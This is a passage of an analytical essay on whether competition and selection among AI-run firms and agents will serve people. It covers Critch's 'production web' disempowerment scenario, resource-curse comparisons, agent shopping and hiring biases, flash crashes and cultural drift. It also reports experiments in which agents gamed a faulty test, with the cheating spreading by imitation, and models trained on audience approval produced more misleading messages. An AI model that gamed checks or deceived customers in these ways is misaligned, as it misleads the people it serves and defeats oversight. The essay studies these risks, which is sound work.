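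People's share falls in the last column, but the amount spent on them still nearly triples. They could buy far more of anything that becomes more plentiful as output grows. But nobody can make more land. If people and institutions bid for the same land, and each gets an amount proportional to its spending, people's share of the land falls from 30 to 23 percent. Their position would then resemble that of Sugden's hunters, who have less game as their neighbors' farms grow.

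With only these two institutions, the share of output spent on people cannot fall below 20 percent. A newcomer that spends nothing on people could push it lower. If the newcomer starts with an output of 1 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, it has little effect after 20 rounds, when the average share is 21.5 percent. After 100 rounds, the share is about 0.3 percent, although the amount spent on people has grown more than four-thousandfold.

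The example assumes that spending on people stops paying for itself and that it slows growth a great deal, which are the two most disputed points.

### Firms that trade with one another

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had already imagined an economy of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's accounts and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software manage the staff directly, and firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. With enough robots, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it, and the last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

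For a long time people benefit from this. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so courts that judge companies by their harm to consumers find no fault. But the software's real goals are whatever its early training happened to reward, and board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. Eventually the firms use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

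Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling out of use. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where a distracted walker catches up with the others, who have kept going. So reforming a single company, or even a single country, may not be enough to change the outcome. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or decline in importance.

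The weak point of the story is that somebody owns these firms. If the software does what shareholders want, it's hard to see why it would let them run out of water. Keeping them alive needn't cost much either. Suppose two firms each earn enough to grow by 10 percent a round. One reinvests all its profits, while the other sets aside 1 percent of them for people and grows by 9.9 percent. After 100 rounds, the first firm is only about 10 percent larger. In the example of the two institutions, the gap was nearly sevenfold after 20 rounds.

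Supervision could cost a firm far more than food does. A board that insists on approving every large deal may lose most of them to competitors that let their software act without approval. So the board does the same, even if the software warns that this will lead to more decisions the board dislikes. Every board might prefer that they all slow down, but none can do so alone without losing business. This seems a more believable route to Critch's ending than machines that pursue production for its own sake, though it still requires a great many boards to do nothing while the water runs low.

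### The example of oil states

We have some evidence of how governments act when they can do without their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their power, through votes or revolt. A rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil, doesn't need the taxes and so has less reason to build schools. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

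Drago and Laine expect AI to have an effect similar to oil's, but stronger, on the states and companies that get their income from it. Oil runs out and needs people to pump it, ship it and guard the wells, while AI could keep improving and could eventually do the guarding as well.

Oil money allows rulers to neglect their people but doesn't compel them to. A position paper, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), also draws the comparison with rentier states, but it names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell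 from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Norway did even better, putting its oil income into a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Havro and Santiso (2011), in *Benefiting the Resource Rich*, count Chile as another country that turned resource wealth into growth. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent and honest officials, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies avoided this.

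This is somewhat encouraging for today's rich democracies. But oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still needs a productive population for much of the rest. Norway's example doesn't show whether a democracy would last if its citizens supplied almost none of its revenue.

Oil states also face less competition than the institutions Kulveit describes. If Norway pays good pensions, it doesn't lose its oil to a less generous country. Drago and Laine fear that AI will be different, because a state that taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that don't. The record of oil states therefore shows what rulers do when competition leaves them free to be generous or selfish. If AI puts generous states at a disadvantage, even well-meaning rulers may have less choice.

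### When AI agents buy, hire and lend

Competition among firms has also served people because the customers, employers and lenders were people. This is Whitman's psychological selection. If someone leaves the shopping to an AI agent, their wishes still count, but only as far as the agent understands and acts on them.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to see what such agents respond to. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one that would suit a typical person. The researchers randomized the positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. The agents preferred low prices and high ratings, but they also favored the top row, and which columns they favored varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for GPT-4.1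 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some brands of stapler never sold. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, a change that could cut a seller's sales through no fault of the seller.

Sellers can learn to exploit these habits. When the researchers had a second AI agent rewrite a product's description, the product gained significant market share in a quarter of the experiments, even though the product itself had not changed.

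*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) put AI agents on both sides of a simulated market for Mexican food and building work. The customers' agents got close to the best possible results when the search tool worked ideally. But every model tended to accept the first offer, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A market like this would select for restaurants that answer quickly, regardless of the quality of their food.

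Developers have since replaced all these models, and Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical items. So these quirks may not last. But people don't notice when their agent does badly, and that could be harder to fix.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without checking back with them. In parallel runs, whose deals nobody carried out, the researchers secretly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more for an item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer,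 in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had both models across these parallel runs, 11 preferred the weaker one's results.

Most of the volunteers enjoyed the experiment, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, so the agents were evidently useful. But customers can't drop a bad agent over losses they never see, so selection by satisfied customers would do little to improve the agents' bargaining.

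Employers are also delegating choices to AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI became common, had language models write their own versions, and asked the models to judge them. After controlling for quality, they found that the major models favored their own versions over the human ones, with a bias of 67 to 82 percent. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own resumes.

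An earlier experiment suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain this. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose between two products, one described by a person and the other by GPT-4. In one version of the test, it chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88 percent of the time. A small group of human research assistants preferred GPT-4's descriptions only 28 percent of the time.

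AI agents may still deal with people despite this bias. An applicant can use the same model as the employer, and Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent with simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the resume. But while the bias lasts, it favors whoever has access to the right model, and an AI-run firm is likely to have it.

Lending could favor such firms even if the agents had no bias. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that investors may eventually get the best returns by pooling their capital and letting a few human or AI agents manage it for profit. Once spending on people is only a cost, the frugal institution in the example is the safer borrower. An agent pursuing profit as its investors asked would therefore offer that institution cheaper loans, and it would grow even faster.

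### Would people still have work?

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. The same principle explains why a country can gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself.

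Suppose an hour of computing power can design ten machine parts or answer ten letters, while a person can design one part or answer five letters in an hour. A person who spends an hour answering letters frees half an hour of computing power, enough to design five more parts. The employer gains from hiring the person only if the hourly wage is below the price of that half hour of computing. The person can therefore earn up to $20 an hour if an hour of computing costs $40, but only up to 50 cents if it costs $1.

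The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where computing power can do all economically valuable work. The only work that may remain exclusively human is "supplementary" work, which growth doesn't depend on. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero. Labor's share can fall this way without wages falling. If output grew a hundredfold while total wages stayed the same, labor's share would drop from, say, 60 percent to 0.6 percent.

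Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts the comparative-advantage argument for the short term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as expecting AI eventually to become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the argument no longer applies. Strictly speaking, it applies as long as computing power is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Workers can earn such a wage only if the computing power that could replace them stays expensive compared with food and housing.

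The second condition would fail in Restrepo's model even with good wages. If growth doesn't depend on human work, a firm gains no lasting competitive advantage by treating its workers well.

### Customers and owners

Firms need customers as well as workers, but this protects people only if they have an income, and if it doesn't come from wages, it has to come from property or the state. Drago and Laine expect AI companies, landlords and energy suppliers to do very well by trading with one another and with governments, even as café chains lose their customers. Some of the demand might even come from AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the human owner of a successful AI-run company might let the AI use part of the company's assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary.

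*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will no longer earn wages, but points out that some will still own capital, which will bring in a great deal of income and which superhuman AI can invest for them. *How to Count AIs* also notes that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. This is a good answer to the claim that humans as a whole must become economically powerless. Retired people already receive dividends from companies that their pension funds own, without working for them.

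By the post's own account, though, only a small fraction of people own capital of this kind, so everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on taxes. The reply also assumes that the law will continue to protect owners' claims and that owners can still direct what they own, which is doubtful if competition has pushed them to stop supervising it. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains that economists writing about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work) let the numbers change but keep the structure of society fixed.

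Property is part of that structure. AI-run firms would presumably also want secure property and enforceable contracts with one another, so they would have a reason to keep courts. But those courts would not necessarily uphold the claims of people who contribute nothing. American colonists had property law, but it did little to protect the hunters whose land they wanted.

### Votes

The economic replies all depend on politics, because governments enforce property rights and collect taxes. *How to Count AIs* asserts that humans will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". If so, a majority without capital could tax AI-run firms and share out the proceeds.

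David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is less confident. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he calls liberal democracy an "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, voters could lose their power once states stop needing them. But institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them. Whitman counted outdated traits among the failures of evolution, but in this case their persistence would help people. Norway's voters, for instance, kept control of the oil money although the state could have pumped the oil without most of them.

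Jedlička objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. They may also act on expectations alone, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank by making customers withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest upheavals could come before the AI systems that people fear, and could turn the process in several directions.

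He is persuasive about the missing conflict. It would be strange if hundreds of millions of people lost their livelihoods quietly. But past protesters had much of their power because they were needed. A strike stops a factory only if the factory needs workers, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd protect it only if the government has no other way to attack it. Opposition is therefore more likely to succeed early, while people can still withhold labor or obedience that institutions need. *Token Taxes* similarly argues that governments should pass its proposed tax on the units of text that AI models process before they lose the incentive to do so.

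A country that acts alone would still face competition from rivals with lower taxes. How much it would lose depends on the rate. A levy of 1 percent on the profits firms would otherwise reinvest barely slows growth, as the arithmetic for the two firms showed, and in a very rich economy it could support many people.

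## What happens when selection runs faster than people can see the results?

A government can tax or ban a harmful practice only after somebody notices the harm. The third of the four conditions is therefore that harm shows in time, and in some groups before it shows in all. In the past, cultural evolution was usually slow enough to meet this condition. A harmful norm took centuries to spread from one people to the next, so the first people to adopt it had lived with the results for generations before the last ones did, whereas software can spread in an afternoon.

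### Unlimited time and a stable environment

Whitman held that evolution needs unlimited time and an unchanging environment to reach an optimal result. Given unlimited time, random variation should eventually produce every possible rule, and a process that always keeps the better rule should end with the best one. But if the environment changes, a species or custom has only until the next change to adapt.

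Real evolution never meets either requirement, but machine speed brings it closer to the first. A company can test more variants of a program overnight than a village could test customs in a thousand years. If the environment didn't change, this speed would only help. The rules of chess don't change, for example, so a program that plays millions of games against itself keeps getting better.

In markets, however, most of the environment of a trading program or pricing agent consists of other programs. If they all become a hundred times faster, each can adapt a hundred times as often, but its rivals also change a hundred times as often, so it gets no closer to a settled optimum. Whitman adds that when new traits alter the environment, trait B may replace trait A, C may replace B, and then A may replace C. A population can repeat this cycle forever without improving, and faster selection only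 makes the cycle repeat more often.

People are part of the environment too, and their lives don't speed up when selection does. A child still takes about eighteen years to grow up, and the cancers that asbestos causes usually appear decades after exposure. Very fast selection therefore adapts practices to the effects that appear within one short round, which leaves out most of the slow effects on people.

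### A harm that takes ten years to show

Suppose 1 percent of firms have a new practice, and in each round of competition they gain 5 percent on the rest. More exactly, each round multiplies the ratio of firms with the practice to firms without it by 1.05, so after n rounds

firms with it / firms without it = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

The practice also does serious harm, which nobody can see until ten years after a firm adopts it.

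| Length of a round | Share of firms with the practice when harm first shows | Time until the share passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.6% | 189 years |
| One month | 78% | 15.8 years |
| One week | over 99.9% | 3.6 years |

With yearly rounds, the harm appears while 98 percent of firms still work in the old way, so they can see what happened to the early adopters and avoid the practice. With weekly rounds, almost every firm has had the practice for more than six years by the time the harm appears. The earliest adopters still get into trouble first, but too late to warn the others, which have already done themselves the same damage and will see it within four years.

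The practice reaches half of all firms after 95 rounds. The danger therefore depends on how many rounds happen before the harm shows, not on speed alone. If the harm shows within a month, the practice will have spread only from 1 to 1.2 percent of firms by then, even with weekly rounds.

All this assumes that the gain per round stays at 5 percent however short the round is. That is roughly right if a round is a decision, as when firms compare two programs and some switch, because a firm that decides every week can switch every week. It is wrong if the gain comes from reinvested profits. A firm that grows 5 percent more than its rivals in a year gains only about 0.1 percent on them in a week, and checking more often doesn't make it grow faster. The practice then still reaches only 1.6 percent of firms after ten years, however short the rounds are.

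Real cases will fall in between. A gain of 0.5 percent a week takes the practice to 12 percent of firms in ten years, and 1 percent a week takes it to 64 percent. AI probably pushes cases toward the dangerous end, because a practice that consists of software or instructions to an agent can spread without any firm having to grow, hire or retrain people. Weekly comparisons are also noisy, so firms that switch every week will often copy practices that were only lucky.

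### When everyone runs the same system

Suppose a hundred hospitals each need a system for setting drug doses, and each system has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw. If the hospitals use separately built systems, about five will get a flawed one, and the rest can learn from what happens there. If they all use the same system, there is a 95 percent chance that none has a flawed system and a 5 percent chance that all do. The expected number of hospitals with a flawed system is five in both cases. But if the shared system is flawed, no hospital has better results for comparison, so doctors may take the extra deaths for normal. Selection among hospitals can't remove the flaw either, because the between-group term in the Price equation is zero when the groups don't differ.

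In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit (2026) gives an example of a failure that stayed in one group. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved.

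Nobody holds the belief today, and Kulveit attributes this to the ruin of the community that held it. He compares such beliefs to diseases. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, but if it lives mainly in one species, this does not limit how deadly it is to another. He worries that ideas could come to spread mainly among AI systems, so that harming people would no longer limit their spread.

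One reader replied that there are more than nine million Xhosa today, which suggests that the belief disappeared because survivors saw the disaster and gave it up, not because its followers died out. The same reader thought Kulveit's argument proved too much, since most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to spread, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. That is a good reason not to expect ideas carried by AI to be hostile to people, but it doesn't give us reason to think they will benefit people.

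Widespread use of AI may also reduce the remaining differences between groups. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) warn of "cultural collapse", in which relying on AI-generated content reduces variation and innovation and slows the accumulation of culture. They model people who use AI to complement their own work and people who use it as a substitute, and propose group selection as a safeguard against substitution. This safeguard could work only if groups keep using AI differently from one another, which is harder if they all take their ideas from the same few models.

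### The Flash Crash

Stock markets automated early, so they have the longest record of machines acting faster than people can follow. May 6, 2010 was already a bad day on Wall Street, with fewer buyers than usual, when an investment firm set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in some 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

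The algorithm sold at a pace set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close down 348, as MarketWatch reported in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Some shares briefly changed hands at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post only because they have to quote something.

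The E-mini market steadied after the exchange's software automatically halted trading for five seconds. The regulators' report, excerpted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), concluded that a pause gives traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. A person can hardly find out what is going on in five seconds, so the halt probably helped mainly by interrupting the loop.

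The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, built on this with two trials in 2010, described in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The June trial tested "circuit breakers", which pause trading in a share after an extreme move, and the September trial tested new rules for canceling trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee then proposed a "limit up/limit down" system, which keeps trades within a band around recent prices and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. American exchanges have used a version of this system since 2013.

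### Crashes too short to notice

Much smaller crashes were happening all the time. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. In each, a share's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent. In an earlier draft, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate. The statistical pattern of the crashes changed at about that duration, and they concluded that machines alone were setting prices in shorter events.

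Competition had produced this speed. One company was building a new transatlantic cable to save traders five milliseconds. Each trader gained by being slightly faster than the others, so the market could become too fast for people to supervise even if no trader wanted that.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes to crowding. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so it can use only a few recent price moves. In their model, programs that look at the last m moves have 2^(m+1) possible strategies. A thousand programs that look at three moves share 16 strategies, so on average about sixty follow each one and buy or sell together. If they look at ten moves, there are 2,048 strategies and much less crowding. Price swings then grow only with the square root of the number of traders, whereas in a crowded market they grow in direct proportion to it. Adding a few programs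 that trade against the popular strategies could make the crashes about ten times smaller.

Later data make the crowding explanation less certain. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded American shares per year and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on January 28, during a short squeeze, in which rising prices force people who bet against a share to buy it. Algorithms handled 92 percent of American share volume by 2019. But the events cluster just after the main session opens and just after it closes, when few orders are waiting and a single large one can move the price a long way. Henrichs and colleagues think it makes little difference whether a person or a machine sends that order.

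They may well be right, but they didn't have the full record of waiting orders needed to settle the matter. Crowding could still contribute if many programs cancel their orders at once.

Fast markets have therefore turned out to be tolerable, with frequent tiny crashes and automatic trading halts for the large ones. But trading is an easy case, because a crash shows in the price at once and the exchange can pause trading and cancel the worst trades afterward. If a practice hurts people ten years later, nothing would trigger a pause when it was adopted, and nobody could undo its effects by the time the harm appeared.

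### Do faster corrections make up for it?

Faster selection also helps people repair mistakes. If a safer practice has the advantage once the harm is known, it spreads much sooner with weekly rounds of selection than with yearly ones. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, adds that science can now correct errors that once only selection among cultures could correct. For example, one culture no longer has to die in a famine for another with better ideas about farming to replace it.

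The earlier example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose the 5 percent advantage passes to the safe practice as soon as the harm shows, and that if every firm has given up the safe practice by then, 1 percent go back to it at once. The average firm then spends this long following the harmful practice:

| | Yearly rounds | Weekly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows after one month | 11 weeks | 2 days |
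| Harm shows after ten years | 6 months | 10 years |

So the reply is correct for harm that shows quickly, where faster selection is much safer, but it fails badly for harm that shows slowly, because a correction can't begin to spread until someone knows about the harm.

Better science can move a problem from the second row toward the first, for instance if a blood test reveals damage years before anyone falls ill. But the safe practice must also benefit the people who adopt it. In the fishing village, everyone could see the catch shrinking, yet each person still did better by trading, so more rounds would only have emptied the sea sooner.

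### Hanson's opposite worry

Hanson thinks modern culture is in trouble because selection has become too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver's corrections are good enough for its speed and the bends ahead. A culture similarly needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and its own norms.

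He argues that it had both three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, the world around them changed slowly, and when one went wrong, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbors replace it. Since then, they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one worldwide elite culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. So norms drift, meaning they change without any test of whether the changes help the culture last.

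Hanson exempts technology and business methods, where he sees record rates of innovation, because one firm can change these without waiting for others. He worries about norms that a whole society enforces, which a person can hardly drop alone. His main example is falling birth rates. If present trends continue, he expects population and innovation to decline and small religious groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, to dominate the world in a few centuries. At that rate, such a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years. Hanson admits in a discussion with readers on Overcoming Bias that the projection is naive, but thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

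Some of those readers doubt that selection is weak. One says that ideas spread from mind to mind much faster than populations grow or shrink, and that slavery fell out of favor with few deaths. The American Civil War is a large exception to the claim about slavery. Another reader points to the millions of people who risk their lives to join the rich world culture, which is essentially Hayek's evidence from the shanty towns.

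A third question is by what standard a culture counts as maladaptive. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, and so can't achieve anything else their members want. This is true, but it has the same gap as Hayek's population criterion. Many parents wanted small families, and a culture's failure to last forever doesn't show that it served its members badly while it lasted.

Selection can be too fast in one part of society and too weak in another. In *The End of Culture*, also posted on Overcoming Bias, in July 2026, Hanson argued that drift comes mainly from capitalism, which changes the areas it controls too fast for the others to keep up. In terms of the example, firms' practices go through a round of selection every week, while the norms and laws that should restrain them may go through one in a generation. The loss of variety that Hanson describes makes this worse, for the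 same reason that it is risky for every hospital to use the same system.

His remedies are less convincing. He proposes either letting markets run much more of life or replacing the accidental evolution of culture with "deliberate steering" by more competent governments. Hayek would have called the second proposal constructivism.

In two pieces on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also hopes that AI could help with cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he reasons that people could copy digital minds so cheaply that the minds' wages would fall to subsistence, exposing them to the poverty and war that once disciplined peasant cultures. Strict human control could prevent them from forming their own cultures, so he counts prolonged drift among the costs of AI safety work. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that market competition among AI systems could end the drift if people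 neither protect the systems from competition nor force them to share human culture.

One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether". Hanson's remedy is open to this objection because it strengthens selection without making a culture's success depend on people. Peasant cultures whose practices starved their members died out, but an AI culture could keep growing even if its practices starved people.

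## What has competition among AI agents favored so far?

Evidence can partly answer whether competition among AI systems favors traits that hurt people. Since 2024, researchers have put competing agents into simulated markets, games and programming teams to see which traits spread. Economists have also studied what happened when German filling stations let software set their prices.

A trait can spread among AI agents in three different ways, which makes the evidence easy to misread. Suppose sales agents at online stores used to describe products honestly and now mostly exaggerate. Developers may have trained the agents on whichever pitches sold best (training toward a score). The agents may have copied exaggerated pitches from other agents (imitation). Or no agent may have changed, but stores with honest agents closed and stores with exaggerating agents took over their customers (survival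 in a market).

Only imitation and market survival resemble the selection Hayek described, because nobody in his history chose what to select for. In training, a developer chooses the measure of success, much as the researchers who bred hens in groups chose egg production. A developer can correct a bad measure alone, but can't change what is profitable in a market without others.

### Training on what wins customers

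El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training toward a score supplied by a simulated audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, commented on both versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

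Afterward the trained model competed with its original self on new products, candidates and stories. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the variant that included the comments:

| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
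| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts, they became less common. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different variants of the training. The variant that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deception by less than 6 percent.

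Misleading claims explain little of Llama's improvement in the sales task. They rose by about 0.3 percentage points, or one pitch in 300. Even if every one of those extra pitches turned a loss into a win, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points that the model gained. Most of the gain must have come from something else in the writing, and the false claims came along with it, which would make them a hitchhiking trait in Whitman's catalog of failures. Qwen's sales pitches won only slightly more often than before, yet misleading claims in them rose by 40 percent. Because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, some of that rise may even come from retraining itself, regardless of what the audience liked.

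El and Zou showed people 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and people chose the trained model's version 56 percent of the time. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", which the original description never mentioned. A real buyer would find out what the case was made of and might return it or leave a bad review. The simulated audience never received the product, so the experiment tests selection by first impressions. A store that trained its agent on sales minus returns might get a more honest agent, but nothing similar would restrain a campaign statement or a post that readers never check.

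A developer can use this kind of training to reproduce the effect of market selection within one company. A store that trains directly on sales can replace honest agents with exaggerating ones overnight, whereas competition among stores might take years and would require honest stores to close first.

### Agents that copy one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on imitation. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

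Each agent had to write a short program and could run the tests that would check it. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An honest agent therefore failed or reported the bad test, while a cheating agent wrote a program that gave the wrong answer only in the case that test checked.

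Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code from earlier rounds, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected by the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, because a team in which nobody has cheated probably has a problem that is less tempting to cheat on. But when Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the record, the share of cheaters still rose from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. (Luna's starting figure is high because the team instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone led many agents to cheat.)

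Catching the cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the code, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the rejected code, and 59 of 172 cheated. Vaid thinks acceptance works as a kind of permission, which agents often mentioned in their written reasoning. But the record also gave them a working method, which probably explains why some copied a rejected cheat.

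The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 percent in the first round afterward to 30 percent three rounds later. It reached 34 percent in networks with random links and 26 percent in networks where neighbors were mostly linked to one another's neighbors. A higher share in the random networks is what one would expect if mixing groups makes it harder for honest groups to stay honest, but the experiment was too small to show whether it does.

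Hayek's account includes this kind of imitation. Steele pointed out that people who copy others may misjudge what made them successful, and imitation among agents has the same weakness. Vaid's agents could see that a program had passed, but passing did not depend on being correct. The team's record would have spread a practice that whoever ordered the program had expressly forbidden, along with a wrong answer built into the code.

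Other results are much less alarming. A custom has to survive the replacement of the people who follow it, and cheating mostly didn't. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on its next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

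Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. In one test with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when a warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated.

And Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

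Honest programs always failed in these experiments, so agents had no successful honest work to copy. This limits what the results can show about competition, because they measure how fast cheating spreads when honest programs can't pass. In most jobs a good program also passes the tests, and a team that can copy good programs may have much less reason to copy ones that cheat.

### Cooperation over ten generations

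Imitation can also spread generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let small societies of language-model agents evolve. The models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment's design is closer than those of the other studies to how Hayek's successors model cultural evolution.

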